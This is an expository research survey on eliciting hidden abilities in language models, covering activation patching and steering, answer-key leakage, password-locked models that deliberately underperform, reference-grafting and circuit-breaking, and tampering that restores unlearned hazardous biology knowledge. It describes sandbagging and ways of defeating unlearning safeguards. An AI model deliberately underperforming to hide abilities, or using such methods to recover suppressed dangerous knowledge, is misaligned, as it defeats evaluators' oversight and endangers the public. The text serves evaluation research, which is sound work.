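A patch may help only because it carries over work the model had already finished in its reasoning. To check for this, an evaluator can give the model the text of that reasoning up to the patched token and then ask for the answer immediately. If this works as well as the patch, an ordinary input can supply the same help, and the patch hasn't shown an ability that inputs fail to elicit.

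### A change in how the model answers

The direct-answer prompt told the model not to show its steps, but it often did so after a patch from step-by-step reasoning. In these patched runs, the model was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote a full solution, 51.8% when it wrote only equations, 36.6% when it wrote a single abbreviated step, and 10.8% when it gave a bare answer.

The figure for bare answers is barely higher than the 8.7% the model scored without any patch. This suggests that the patches worked mainly by getting the model to write out a solution, which a prompt can also do. The comparison is rough because the four groups contain different mixes of questions, but the results with a tight length limit suggest the same thing. When the model had fewer than 25 output tokens, the most successful patches came from late in the reasoning, and finding them required searching at least 50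 locations.

Mehrafarin and colleagues also tested whether any disturbance would have the same effect. When they replaced the states in about 65,000 successful patches with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% still produced the right answer. More did when the replacement kept part of the original direction, up to 82.5% for the closest match. They conclude that disturbance alone accounts for roughly a fifth of the effect and that the content of the state accounts for the rest.

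However, that content could be a partial solution to the question or just a tendency to reason in steps. Patching in a state from the model's reasoning about a different question would distinguish these possibilities, because that state would carry the tendency without the solution. The random-vector test also covered only patches that had already worked. An evaluator would learn more by trying random vectors as many times as the real states and counting how many questions the model then answers correctly.

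*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that a change of mode can be detected by watching for internal features that become active when a model reasons. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks hidden states down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers often label a feature as a "reasoning" feature if it is much more active in step-by-step solutions than in other text.

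Ma and colleagues tested such features in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Inserting a few tokens associated with a feature into text without reasoning activated between 45% and 90% of the features. For the remaining features, a language model wrote non-reasoning text that activated them and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. In a small test, strengthening the features barely changed benchmark scores. The features may therefore track words like "wait" that often accompany reasoning.

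Reading the outputs is more reliable. The evaluator should set the same length limit with and without the injection and score bare answers separately from written solutions.

### Building the injection from the answer key

Mehrafarin and Konstas followed up in November 2026 with *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, which covers 25 tasks in arithmetic, logic, common sense and language. They again patched states from written reasoning into a direct-answer run, this time in three late layers, and graded each result against the correct answer. For each question, they averaged the states that had led to the right answer (c⁺) and those that had not (c⁻). They then computed

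d = c⁺ − 0.5 c⁻

and rotated the state of the last prompt token until it pointed along d, without changing its length. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy from 46% to 85%. Written reasoning reached only 69%, and took 197 tokens per question on average instead of 19. Qwen 2.5 7B improved from 52% to 86%.

These gains are poor evidence of a hidden ability, because the vectors were built using the correct answers. Suppose a researcher asks a model how a hidden coin landed. Some patches make the model write "heads" and others "tails". The researcher looks at the coin, selects the patches that gave the right answer, and builds a direction from them. With that direction, the model will usually name the correct side, even though it has no way of knowing how the coin landed.

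Of the 25 tasks, 22 had two possible answers or a short list of lettered options, so the method could have worked in much the same way on those. The arithmetic tasks are harder to explain this way. On one GSM8K problem, Llama answered 121 without the rotation. With the rotation, it wrote a short calculation ending in "$21 + $50 = $71", which looks more like solving the problem than repeating a number the vector contained. But written reasoning already solved 85% of the GSM8K questions, so ordinary inputs can bring out this ability too.

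Mehrafarin and Konstas present the directions as a way to find out what the model's internal states can reach, and leave producing them without the answers to future work. Their first attempts failed. Averaging the directions over all questions in a task left Llama's accuracy at 46%, even though they tested the average on the same questions it came from. A model they trained to predict the direction from the prompt gave no improvement either. The failure of the average also counts against the explanation that the directions simply switch the model into reasoning in steps, because a general tendency to do so should have survived the averaging.

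An evaluator can test for this problem with a shuffled answer key. The evaluator grades the patches against a randomly chosen wrong answer for each question, builds the directions as before, and checks how often the model gives those wrong answers. If it gives them about as often as it gave the right ones, the vectors were supplying the answers.

The same leak occurs on a smaller scale whenever a researcher picks the best patch for each question separately. A choice among 496 patches can convey up to log₂ 496 ≈ 9 bits per question, enough in principle to identify one answer from a list of about 500. If the researcher uses one patch for the whole test set, the choice conveys at most about 9 bits about all the test answers combined, and none if the researcher chose the patch using other items.

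### Supplying a state or pushing an answer

Suppose an injection makes a model name Yoko Ono as the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". The injection may have given the later layers the performer's identity, John Lennon, which they then used to look up his wife, or it may have made the words "Yoko Ono" more likely without any lookup. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) designed a test that can distinguish these two cases.

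They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a puzzle in which a list of moves changes a state. The state consists of a region, with four possible values, and a phase, with two. The region depends only on which moves have occurred, but the phase also depends on their order, so the model has to keep track of it. The model learned to write down the state after each move.

During a run, the researchers changed the hidden state of the token that recorded the current phase so that it encoded the opposite phase, but left the written text unchanged. If the later layers used the edited phase, the model should apply the next move to it and write a different next phase. It did so 80% of the time under one set of rules and 91% under another. Edits of the same kind in random directions had this effect about 2% of the time.

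The edit might still have pushed the model towards one particular output. To test this, the researchers ran a move-swap control, in which they kept the edited state and changed the next move. The output changed accordingly. The model gave the phase that followed from the move it was given more often than the phase that the other move would have produced, by 57 and 68 percentage points.

Another control injected a state from a run where the opposite phase had really occurred and had led to a different next phase. Under the first set of rules, the model followed the current move 80% of the time and repeated the other run's outcome 20%. A Mistral model trained on the same puzzle gave similar or stronger results.

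The experiment shows what a genuine change of state looks like, but not that ordinary models store information this neatly, because these models had trained on thousands of examples with the intermediate states written out. Evaluators can still adapt the test to other tasks. For the question about "Imagine", they could inject the same state and ask where the performer was born. If the state encodes John Lennon, the model should answer "Liverpool", which it will not do if the vector only promotes "Yoko Ono". They could also inject a different singer's state and see whether the model names that singer's spouse.

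Shih and colleagues then examined a common kind of steering vector, built by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts with worked examples. They used one vector to change English verbs from present to past tense in Qwen and another to translate English into Spanish in Llama. In each test prompt, they mismatched the worked examples' questions and answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They measured how far each injection shifted the model towards the right answer on 64 prompts per model.

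The table gives the shifts as percentages of a reference, which comes from replacing the last token's states at the chosen layer and every later layer with the corresponding states from a prompt with correct examples. Because the replacement includes the final layer, it exactly reproduces the model's answer to that prompt.

| Injection | Qwen (%) | Llama (%) |
|---|---|---|
| State from the correct prompt, one layer only | 1.4 | −1.5 |
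| Steering vector at its usual strength | 54.4 | 82.4 |
| Steering vector shrunk to a natural size | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Other directions at the usual strength | 17.5 to 66.5 | −31.6 to 8.5 |

At their usual strength, the vectors were much larger than the typical difference between the last token's state with correct examples and its state with mismatched ones (77 times as large in Qwen and 26 times in Llama). They therefore did not work by restoring the state the model would normally have had at that layer.

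In Llama, the vector's direction mattered, since equally large vectors in other directions did little. In Qwen, however, three other directions worked at least as well as the vector for the task. When the researchers gave the answers new labels, the unsteered models adapted, but the effect of steering did not switch to the new labels, so part of that effect was evidently tied to particular output words.

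Shih and colleagues tested one task and one layer per model, which they chose because steering worked well there. The first row of the table also shows that an injection can fail even when the injected state is correct. The state came from a run that had the right examples, but injecting it at a single layer had almost no effect, probably because the model also relies on information in other layers or tokens.

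A natural size doesn't guarantee that an injection is sound either. Mehrafarin and Konstas raised accuracy by 39 points with a rotation that left the state's length unchanged, but they had used the answer key to construct the rotation's direction.

### The objection that any network can do anything

A more general objection is that latent competence is an empty idea. If an evaluator may choose any input or injection at all, there will always be one that makes the model give the right answer, so every model has every ability. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) gives a definition that makes the problem easy to see. A network computes a function F, and someone wants it to compute another function G. They look for a way of translating inputs, h_in, and a way of translating outputs, h_out, such that

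G(x) ≈ h_out(F(h_in(x)))

Without limits on the translations, this is trivial for any network with enough distinct outputs. For example, h_in can compute the solution itself and then give F an input that makes it output a code for that solution.

Even much weaker translations can make an untrained network do a great deal. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) uses a set of 1,857 rules, each of which replaces two symbols with one or two others. Applied repeatedly, these rules can run any computer program. The researchers took language models with random weights and trained only a codebook, which translates between the rules' symbols and the model's. Above a certain size, the untrained models carried out all 1,857 rules correctly.

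A trained Llama 4 model could do the same given only a suitable prompt. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training adds "programmability", meaning that people can find the right prompt more easily, but does not increase what a language model can compute. On this view, any failure to get a computable result from a model is in principle a failure of prompting.

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained only the vectors assigned to tokens and positions and the final layer that converts a small transformer's state into token scores. The layers in between kept their random weights. With hidden states of 1,024 numbers, these models scored 100% on held-out items in four tasks: adding two numbers modulo 199, adding ten-digit numbers, finding an item in a list, and checking whether brackets balance. Training supplied part of this ability, but testing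 on new items does not reveal that.

The remainder task shows most clearly how much the training supplied. The trained parts had more than 400,000 adjustable values for only 39,601 possible pairs of numbers. Training arranged the token vectors in circles, as in fully trained models that have learned this task. Training only the output step gave 0.4% accuracy on held-out sums, about the rate of guessing. The random layers contributed too, since something has to combine the two numbers, but the circles are a large part of the method.

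Interventions on hidden states face the same objection. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a popular test of whether a network follows a given algorithm. A researcher trains a map that picks out the part of the hidden state corresponding to one step of the algorithm, swaps that part between two runs, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently complex map can match any network to any algorithm.

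Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, which the model should complete with "Juana". With complex maps, language models with random weights passed the swapping test 100% of the time, so a trained injection can produce exactly the predicted changes in a network that cannot do the task. With linear maps, the match was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model. Restricting the map therefore helps, but they see no principled way to decide how complex it may be, since some models may store information non-linearly.

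### Limits on information, search and training

The objection is right that "some injection makes the model do it" is an empty claim. But each of these results depends on something the researchers supplied, and an evaluator can limit what is supplied.

A universal computer can multiply only if someone writes a multiplication program for it. If an evaluator needs such a program to make a language model multiply, most of the ability is in the program. An injection should therefore use only what the original input contains and what the model has worked out from it. If the evaluator supplies an intermediate result, such as the name John Lennon, the test covers only the remaining step.

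The number of tries also needs a limit, and the search for prompts should be allowed about as many. A back-patch does well by this standard because it has no trained parts and its only settings are the token and two layers. No choice of these settings would make a network with random weights name John Lennon's wife.

It is also hard to supply facts through a small trained part. Zhong and Andreas tested how well small transformers could memorise arbitrary pairings. The transformers reached 80.5% with full training, but 4.5% when only their first and last steps were trained. The objection is therefore strongest for short, rule-based tasks with a trained injection, and much weaker for tasks that require a lot of knowledge.

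If the injection has trained parts, the evaluator can repeat the whole procedure, including the training, on the same network with random weights. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) made this comparison in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, using networks trained to recognise objects in photographs. They placed a small picture of a handwritten digit in the middle of a larger image. They trained the pattern surrounding it, then used that pattern unchanged for every digit. They read the networks' first ten object labels as the digits, so that a label such as a kind of fish stood for a number.

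The six trained networks recognised 95% to 98% of the digits. With random weights, five of them recognised only 10% to 45%, where guessing gives 10%, so their earlier training on photographs apparently contributed a great deal. The sixth, ResNet V2 50, scored 95.0% with trained weights and 93.3% with random ones, so its success shows almost nothing about what it had learned from photographs. The low scores are less certain, because Elsayed and colleagues found it very hard to train frames for the random networks, and better methods might have raised those scores.

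A random network is also an easy baseline to beat. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests closer comparisons, such as a model with only one block of layers randomised or a copy saved partway through training. A copy saved just before the model acquired the skills in question would be especially informative, because it would already handle language well.

The table lists each check and the result that would count against a hidden ability. The last check matters only for injections with trained parts.

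| Check | How to run it | Result that counts against a hidden ability |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed injection | Choose all settings on the development set and test once on held-out items | Accuracy falls back to the level without injection |
| Unrelated source | Inject a state from a different question | It works about as well |
| Matched computation | Give an ordinary prompt the same extra tokens or written steps | The prompt does as well |
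| Matched output | Use one length limit and score bare answers separately | The gain comes only from written solutions |
| Shuffled key | Build the injection from randomly chosen wrong answers | The model gives the wrong answers as readily |
| Changed question | Keep the injected state and ask something else about it | The model gives the same answer as before |
| Natural size | Shrink the vector to the usual difference between runs | The effect disappears |
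| Randomised network | Repeat the procedure, including training, with random weights | The scores are similar |

These results differ in weight. If the correct answers to the test items were used to make an injection, its score is not evidence of the model's ability, and the evaluator should discard it. If the injection let the model compute more or write out a solution, the score is still usable, but the evaluator should compare it with the score from the best ordinary input that gives the model the same freedom. A vector that works only at an unnatural size is a weaker warning, because the model may still contribute to the answer. The best way to check is to change the question.

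## Whether the gap can be closed in practice, and by whom

An ability that appears only under injection adds to a model's risk only if somebody can turn it into real performance. Users of a commercial chatbot cannot overwrite its hidden states, but anyone running an open-weight model on their own computer can. According to Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, estimating what people could draw out of a model generally involves comparing their labour and skills with the evaluator's. If an evaluator has worked harder than any likely user, with more expertise and at least as much access, the evaluator's best score is a reasonable upper estimate of the user's.

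### What each method needs

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the task. It changes the weights, so it requires either a copy of them or a fine-tuning service run by the developer. The software is standard, so fine-tuning takes fairly little skill. A common lighter version, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. Much smaller changes can also work. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one.

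A soft prompt is a set of input vectors that are trained while the model's weights stay fixed. The vectors don't have to match any token in the model's vocabulary. Nobody can type a vector that matches no token, so a user needs the weights to train or use a soft prompt. So an evaluator concerned with chatbot users should count soft prompts as injections, even though they enter the model where ordinary inputs do.

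*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) comes close to measuring an input-route gap this way. The model had to draw boxes around objects in aerial, industrial, medical and other specialised pictures, with ten labelled pictures per subject to learn from. On a 100-point precision scale, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 11.3 with hand-written instructions and 12.5 with the best automated prompt search. Soft prompts, made of one to three learned vectors, raised the score to 14.2. The best LoRA add-on also reached 14.2, but it had about 175 million trained parameters, compared with an average of 7,168 for the soft prompts, and it damaged the model's general ability to answer questions about pictures.

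The 1.7-point lead over prompt search is uncertain because it comes from single runs, and repeated runs varied by 20% to 28%. Part of the gain could also be achieved with words. When the researchers loaded the learned vectors and asked the model to describe what it was detecting, the description worked about as well as the best prompt search. On a set of dental pictures, every method scored close to zero.

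Some soft prompts are harder to put into words. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026), 256 learned vectors moved a 20-billion-parameter model's predictions most of the way to those of a version trained further in mathematics, mainly by making the model check its intermediate results. Written instructions to do this did not reproduce the change.

A fixed activation edit changes the hidden states in the same way for every question. It takes little computing power, but the user needs the model's weights and has to find a suitable layer and direction. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama-3.3-70B to answer directly and strengthened a single sparse-autoencoder feature, only at the first token of the answer. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 46.7% to 88.8%, and the average output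 grew from 12 tokens to 53. An ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, which any user could write, reached 96.1%.

The table compares the methods. The amounts of data come from experiments in this section and are not minimum requirements.

| Method | Access | Data | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning | Weights or a fine-tuning service | One worked solution to a few hundred answers | Modest |
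| Soft prompt | Weights | Ten labelled pictures per subject | Moderate, since the position and starting values matter |
| Fixed activation edit | Weights | Two to five pairs of contrasting runs, or 1,000 questions to find a feature | High |
| Fine-tuning all weights | Weights or a fine-tuning service | Up to 128 texts | Modest, but with more computing power |

### Models with a password

Elicitation methods are hard to compare on natural failures, because nobody knows how well the model could have done. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues solved this by hiding abilities on purpose in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models of about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The score with the password showed how much ability there was to recover.

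Greenblatt and colleagues tried to recover the hidden performance by fine-tuning, without using the password. A single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it for writing code, solving competition mathematics and explaining bugs. The multiple-choice questions in MMLU took a few hundred examples. The researchers suggest that a full written solution is more informative than a single letter and harder to memorise.

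The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, which often made mistakes, the models did better than Llama 7B but scored much lower than they did with the password, no matter how many examples they saw. An evaluator may face this problem with a model that outperforms every available human expert.

Reinforcement learning can narrow the gap, because it needs only someone who can recognise a good answer. The model produces many attempts and learns from the successful ones. This recovered most of the hidden performance on code and bug explanations. It worked less well on mathematics, where the locked model imitated such a poor student that it rarely produced a correct solution to learn from.

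### Why steering failed and then worked

*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 benchmark by Hofstätter and colleagues, compared several methods for bringing out hidden abilities in password-locked models and in a version with an extra defence. According to Le, Tan and Williams-King's *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), it found that prompting and fine-tuning could work but adding steering vectors could not. It recommended fine-tuning.

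Le and colleagues tried a different edit. They recorded hidden states with and without the password and took the difference between the two averages as a direction v, scaled to length 1. The edit is

h′ = h − (h · v)v + t·v

Here h · v is the state's position along v, and t is the average position in runs with the password. This edit, which they call reference-grafting, moves every state to the same position along v, whereas adding a steering vector moves every state by the same amount. They applied the edit at up to five layers. Since t did not depend on the question, the edit could not have supplied individual answers.

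They tested it on eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using multiple-choice school science questions. The table shows how much of the hidden performance each method recovered in five of these models, where 0% is the locked score and 100% is the score with the password.

| Model | Grafting (%) | Fine-tuning (%) | Setting the position to zero (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98 | 102 | 34 |
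| Qwen2.5-32B | 94 | 100 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 101 | 101 | 77 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96 | 92 | 68 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100 | 100 | 101 |

Across all eleven models, grafting recovered 94% to 101%. Random noise and random edits recovered almost nothing.

The lock behaved like a switch with a threshold. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the position along v was −28 in locked runs and +68 in unlocked ones. As Le and colleagues moved it from −28 to +68, accuracy stayed at the locked level at first, rose steeply near +31 (about 61% of the way), and then levelled off. Setting the position to zero covers only 29% of the distance, so it usually doesn't reach the threshold.

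This could explain why steering failed earlier. A push that stops short of the threshold hardly changes accuracy, so a researcher who tries several such pushes may conclude that steering does not work. A large enough push should also cross the threshold. However, Le and colleagues' main comparison did not include added steering vectors, so this explanation is inferred from the threshold rather than tested directly. They also ran grafting on three of the benchmark's own locked models, where it recovered 99%, 94% and 44%.

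The researchers had to run the model with the password to find the v and t used in grafting. Anyone who has the password can type it, so if it counts as an allowed input, the input-route gap in these models is about zero. Two to five pairs of runs were enough, and they did not have to cover the subject being tested. Using states recorded on school science questions, grafting recovered about 90% of the hidden performance on a test of hazardous knowledge. A direction estimated without the password recovered only about 28%.

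The direction also has to come from a model locked in the same way. Le and colleagues made other models underperform by instructing them in the prompt to answer incorrectly. The direction from those models recovered about 0% of the performance hidden by a trained lock. An evaluator who suspects that a model is underperforming but doesn't know why may therefore have no usable direction.

The extra defence, circuit-breaking, trains a model to scramble its hidden states when the password is missing. On models with this defence, grafting left the score slightly below the locked level and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%, yet the same models performed almost normally with the password. An evaluator who tried both methods and found nothing would have wrongly concluded that the ability was absent.

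The benchmark's own circuit-broken model also shows how scoring can exaggerate success. Grafting recovered 89% of its hidden performance when judged by the probabilities of the answer letters. When the model had to write freely, much of its text was incoherent, and Le and colleagues put the genuine recovery at 35%.

### Tampering as a cautious estimate

An evaluator may want to know what users could get a model to do with prompts nobody has thought of yet. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) propose borrowing a principle from engineering, where a building has to withstand heavier loads than anyone expects. If changing a model's weights or activations fails to bring out an ability, prompts will probably fail too.

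They tested this on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that researchers had trained, using eight methods, to forget hazardous biology. They measured accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25% and the original model scored 70%. They tried five ways of searching for prompts and six kinds of tampering. Each attack had to work across questions, so it could not force the right answer to a particular one. The table shows accuracy for the best version from five of the eight methods.

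| Forgetting method | After forgetting (%) | Best prompt attack (%) | Best tampering attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

An evaluator who used only the prompt attacks would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed nearly all the knowledge. Fine-tuning on at most 128 texts restored most of it within 16 training steps. TAR was more resistant, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model had difficulty producing fluent text.

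The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues then compared fine-tuning with the UK AI Security Institute's private prompt attacks, which most of the team could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat these on 60 of the models. It is therefore a cautious estimate of what prompts could achieve, but not a guaranteed upper limit. All the models descended from one 8-billion-parameter model, so these proportions may not hold for others.

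Some of the fine-tuning texts were biology papers, so the models may have relearned the material instead of recovering it. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because a single training step on 64 texts raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

Representation rerouting is the same technique as the circuit-breaking that Le and colleagues mostly failed to reverse with fine-tuning. In the other study, fine-tuning did reverse it. Le and colleagues used a smaller model and applied circuit-breaking on top of a password lock, and either difference might explain the conflicting results. Their failure is therefore weak evidence that the defence generally resists fine-tuning.

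### Missed emergencies in medical messages

Results from locked models suggest that hidden abilities are often easy to recover. *Interpretability without actionability*, the hazard detection study mentioned earlier, provides evidence against this. It tested whether Qwen 2.5 7B could identify which of 400 patient messages and case descriptions contained a danger that needed action, such as an allergic reaction or an overdose. The model flagged 65 of the 144 that physicians judged to contain one, or 45%. A linear probe on its hidden states separated dangerous from harmless cases with an AUC of 98.2%.

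The study reports a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model encodes internally and what it outputs. It gets that figure by subtracting 45.1% from 98.2%, but the two numbers measure different things. The 45.1% is the model's sensitivity, the share of dangerous cases it flagged. The 98.2% is the probe's AUC, which measures how well the probe ranks dangerous cases above harmless ones and does not depend on a cut-off.

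The gap is smaller when the probe and the model are compared on the same metric. The model correctly cleared 84.4% of the harmless cases. For a yes-or-no answer, AUC is the average of that figure and sensitivity, so the model's AUC is 64.8%, about 33 points below the probe's. The probe was right on 96% of all cases and the model on 70%, a gap of 26 points in accuracy.

Some of the remaining gap may have come from the scoring program, which looked for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalents such as advice to contact the patient's healthcare provider. A refined version of the program raised the model's measured sensitivity from 45% to 73%.

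Writing style may also explain some of the probe's performance. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 dangerous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages. A rule that labeled every physician-written case dangerous and every real message harmless would have been right 80% of the time, which is better than the model. The probe's AUC was already 96% at the lowest layer, before the model had done much processing. The probe did better than the style rule, so style cannot be the whole explanation, but the study had no control to measure how much it contributed.

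The researchers then tried to make Qwen act on the information. Adding a steering vector, built from the difference between the hazards Qwen had caught and those it had missed, worked best. At the highest strength, Qwen caught 19 of the 79 hazards it had previously missed (24%) but missed 4 of the 65 it had previously caught. The researchers built the vector from the same 144 cases they tested it on, so it might do worse on new ones. They also didn't compare it with a random vector at that strength.

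At one tenth of the maximum strength, the steering vector corrected five hazards and lost five, while a random vector corrected seven and lost seven. The steering vector's net gain grew to 10 at half the maximum strength and 15 at the maximum. Stronger steering might have helped more, so 24% may not be the most this method can achieve.

Another method set 20 hazard-linked sparse-autoencoder features to the levels they had in successful cases. It corrected none of the missed hazards and lost none of the correct detections. Changing random features had no effect either, so the edit may have been too weak to influence the output. In a different model, Steerling-8B, the most successful version of a third method corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but lost 25 of 47 correct detections, which was no better than random changes.

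The study did not try fine-tuning, which had worked best on the locked models, so these results do not show that the ability was out of reach.

### A lock is not a blocked input

A locked model has a switch because someone trained it to answer well with a password and badly without it. A researcher can therefore ask the same question both ways and compare the model's two states. No such pair existed for the hazards that Qwen missed. The steering vector had to come from other cases that the model had happened to get right, and these may have differed from the missed hazards in many ways unrelated to the error.

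Greenblatt and colleagues list further reasons why their locks may be easier to undo than natural failures:

- A lock can depend on one simple condition, while a natural failure may depend on the context in more complicated ways.
- They had trained the models to be good at the hidden task, which may have kept the skill close to the surface.
- The weak answers were imitations of good ones, so reinforcement learning had some successes to build on.

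They also tested whether a lock is easier to remove when a model acquires it late. In a toy task, small models that had the lock from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it later. Even the models locked from the start needed little data, which is some evidence that the main results do not depend entirely on how the lock was added.

A more basic difference between an encoding failure and a lock is that the correction an encoding failure needs changes with the question. When a model works out too late that John Lennon performed "Imagine", back-patching helps by moving a state that represents Lennon, but the next question needs a different singer. A fixed edit makes the same change every time, so it can switch the model into another way of working but cannot supply the missing name. The 94% to 101% recovery on locked models is therefore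 weak evidence about whether a fixed edit could close this kind of gap.

Fine-tuning could in principle help, because it can change how the layers encode each question. It helped with Singh and colleagues' shape-counting task, but not with Balesni and colleagues' two-hop questions about invented facts.

### Teaching or eliciting

Enough fine-tuning can give a model an ability it never had, so a rise in accuracy after training does not prove that the model already had the ability. The evaluator has to ask how much the training data contributed.

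The number of examples is a useful clue. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn it into a formal measure. For each training example, they record the model's loss just before it trains on that example. In bits, the loss is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The excess description length is then

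EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n·L

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The measure estimates how much information the model took from the training data that also helps on new items.

Suppose two models start by guessing on four-option questions, with a loss of 2 bits per answer, and both end at 0.2 bits after 1,000 examples. The first makes all of its improvement after one example, so its excess, the total loss above the final level, is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 bits. The second improves steadily, so its loss averages 0.9 bits above the final level and its excess is about 900 bits. The second model learned far more from the data, even though both models have the same first and last scores.

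A single example can have a large effect when the model only has to find out what the user wants. Donoway and colleagues point out that "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all reasonable replies to "What is 2 + 2?". One demonstration shows the model which reply is wanted without teaching it any arithmetic. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits from a single example can often unlock much of the best performance a language model reaches.

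New skills with many parts tend to produce a different training curve. If a task depends on 50 separate facts and each example covers one at random, covering them all takes about 225 examples on average. Progress can speed up as the model learns the last facts. Donoway and colleagues derive this from a deliberately simple theoretical model, so real training curves may be less regular.

A fast improvement can also be misleading. If a model loses marks for writing "The answer is 12" where the test expects "12", a few examples will raise its score whether or not it has any hidden ability in mathematics. Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring the loss only on the answer itself. The measure also depends on the training method, so an evaluator should use the same method for every model being compared.

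Tests on tasks outside the training data also suggest that fine-tuning can release skills a model already has. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned a locked model on one area of mathematics, its performance returned in the other areas too. Training on code could also help unlock mathematics, and vice versa, even when the two had different passwords. The examples from one area did not demonstrate the skills needed for the other, so the training probably did not teach them.

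Another check is to train on poor answers. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on a weak model's answers, accuracy rose slightly on two of their four tasks. Those answers could hardly have taught the locked model to outperform the weak one, so the training must have partly unlocked an ability it already had.

Vision-language models have shown much less transfer. *Testing the Limits of Fine-Tuning for Improving Visual Cognition* (2025) examines tasks such as judging from a picture whether a tower of blocks will fall. Across a range of models and datasets, fine-tuning did not reliably carry over to related tasks, such as judging taller towers or blocks that looked different. This suggests that the models learned something specific to the training pictures, rather than that training let them use a general understanding of stability they already had.

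Failure to transfer is weaker evidence than success, because a model can have several separate barriers to using its abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a subject outside the lock's training data was not very effective at unlocking the subjects inside it, even though the model certainly had the hidden abilities. An evaluator should try several related tasks before concluding that training taught the skill.

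## Whether dangerous-capability evaluations come out too low

If some abilities come out only under injection, a dangerous-capability evaluation that relies on ordinary inputs will miss them, and a developer could release a model that is more dangerous than its scores suggest. For this to be a general problem, four things have to be true:

1. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, have an input-route gap.
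2. They have it on dangerous tasks, and not just on arithmetic and trivia.
3. The elicitation that evaluators already carry out does not close it.
4. Someone who wants to misuse the model could close it.

All four have to hold for the same model, task and person. The gap is also only one reason why a score may be too low. Let S be the score an evaluator reports, B the best score that any permitted input could reach, and G the input-route gap measured against B. The model's best possible performance then exceeds the reported score by

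(B − S) + max(0, G)

The first term is ordinary under-elicitation, which better prompts, tools and more room to reason can reduce. The second term is what remains after the best possible prompting.

### Evidence from frontier models and dangerous tasks

Direct evidence for the first premise would require injections into a current frontier model. The largest model in the back-patching experiments was Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model that had to answer without writing out its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra can handle much longer chains of lookups without writing out its reasoning, at least when the prompt contains all the facts, so newer models may not fail in the same way.

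A frontier model could still have a gap on harder problems, such as the number puzzles that Astra mostly fails without written reasoning. Nobody knows how many more of these puzzles Astra would solve with an injection.

The closest evidence for the second premise comes from models that researchers had trained to forget hazardous biology. Tampering with some of these models recovered far more of that knowledge than prompting did. But the training had created this gap, and fine-tuning closed most of it without injection. The result is a good reason to distrust such training as a safeguard, but it doesn't show that models have such gaps when nobody has tried to suppress their knowledge. The same applies to the password-locked models that recovered their scores on hazardous knowledge after grafting.

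### How hard evaluators already try

In September 2026, Anthropic released the same model weights in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes tests for two thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for catastrophic risks. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known kind of chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the scarce experts without whom a new kind of such weapon is currently very hard to develop.

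A model that refuses to answer a question scores badly even if it knows the answer. Anthropic therefore used a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual safeguards against harmful requests, for several of the CB-1 scores and for the trials with human participants. This version still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks, but Anthropic does not think this significantly affected its conclusions.

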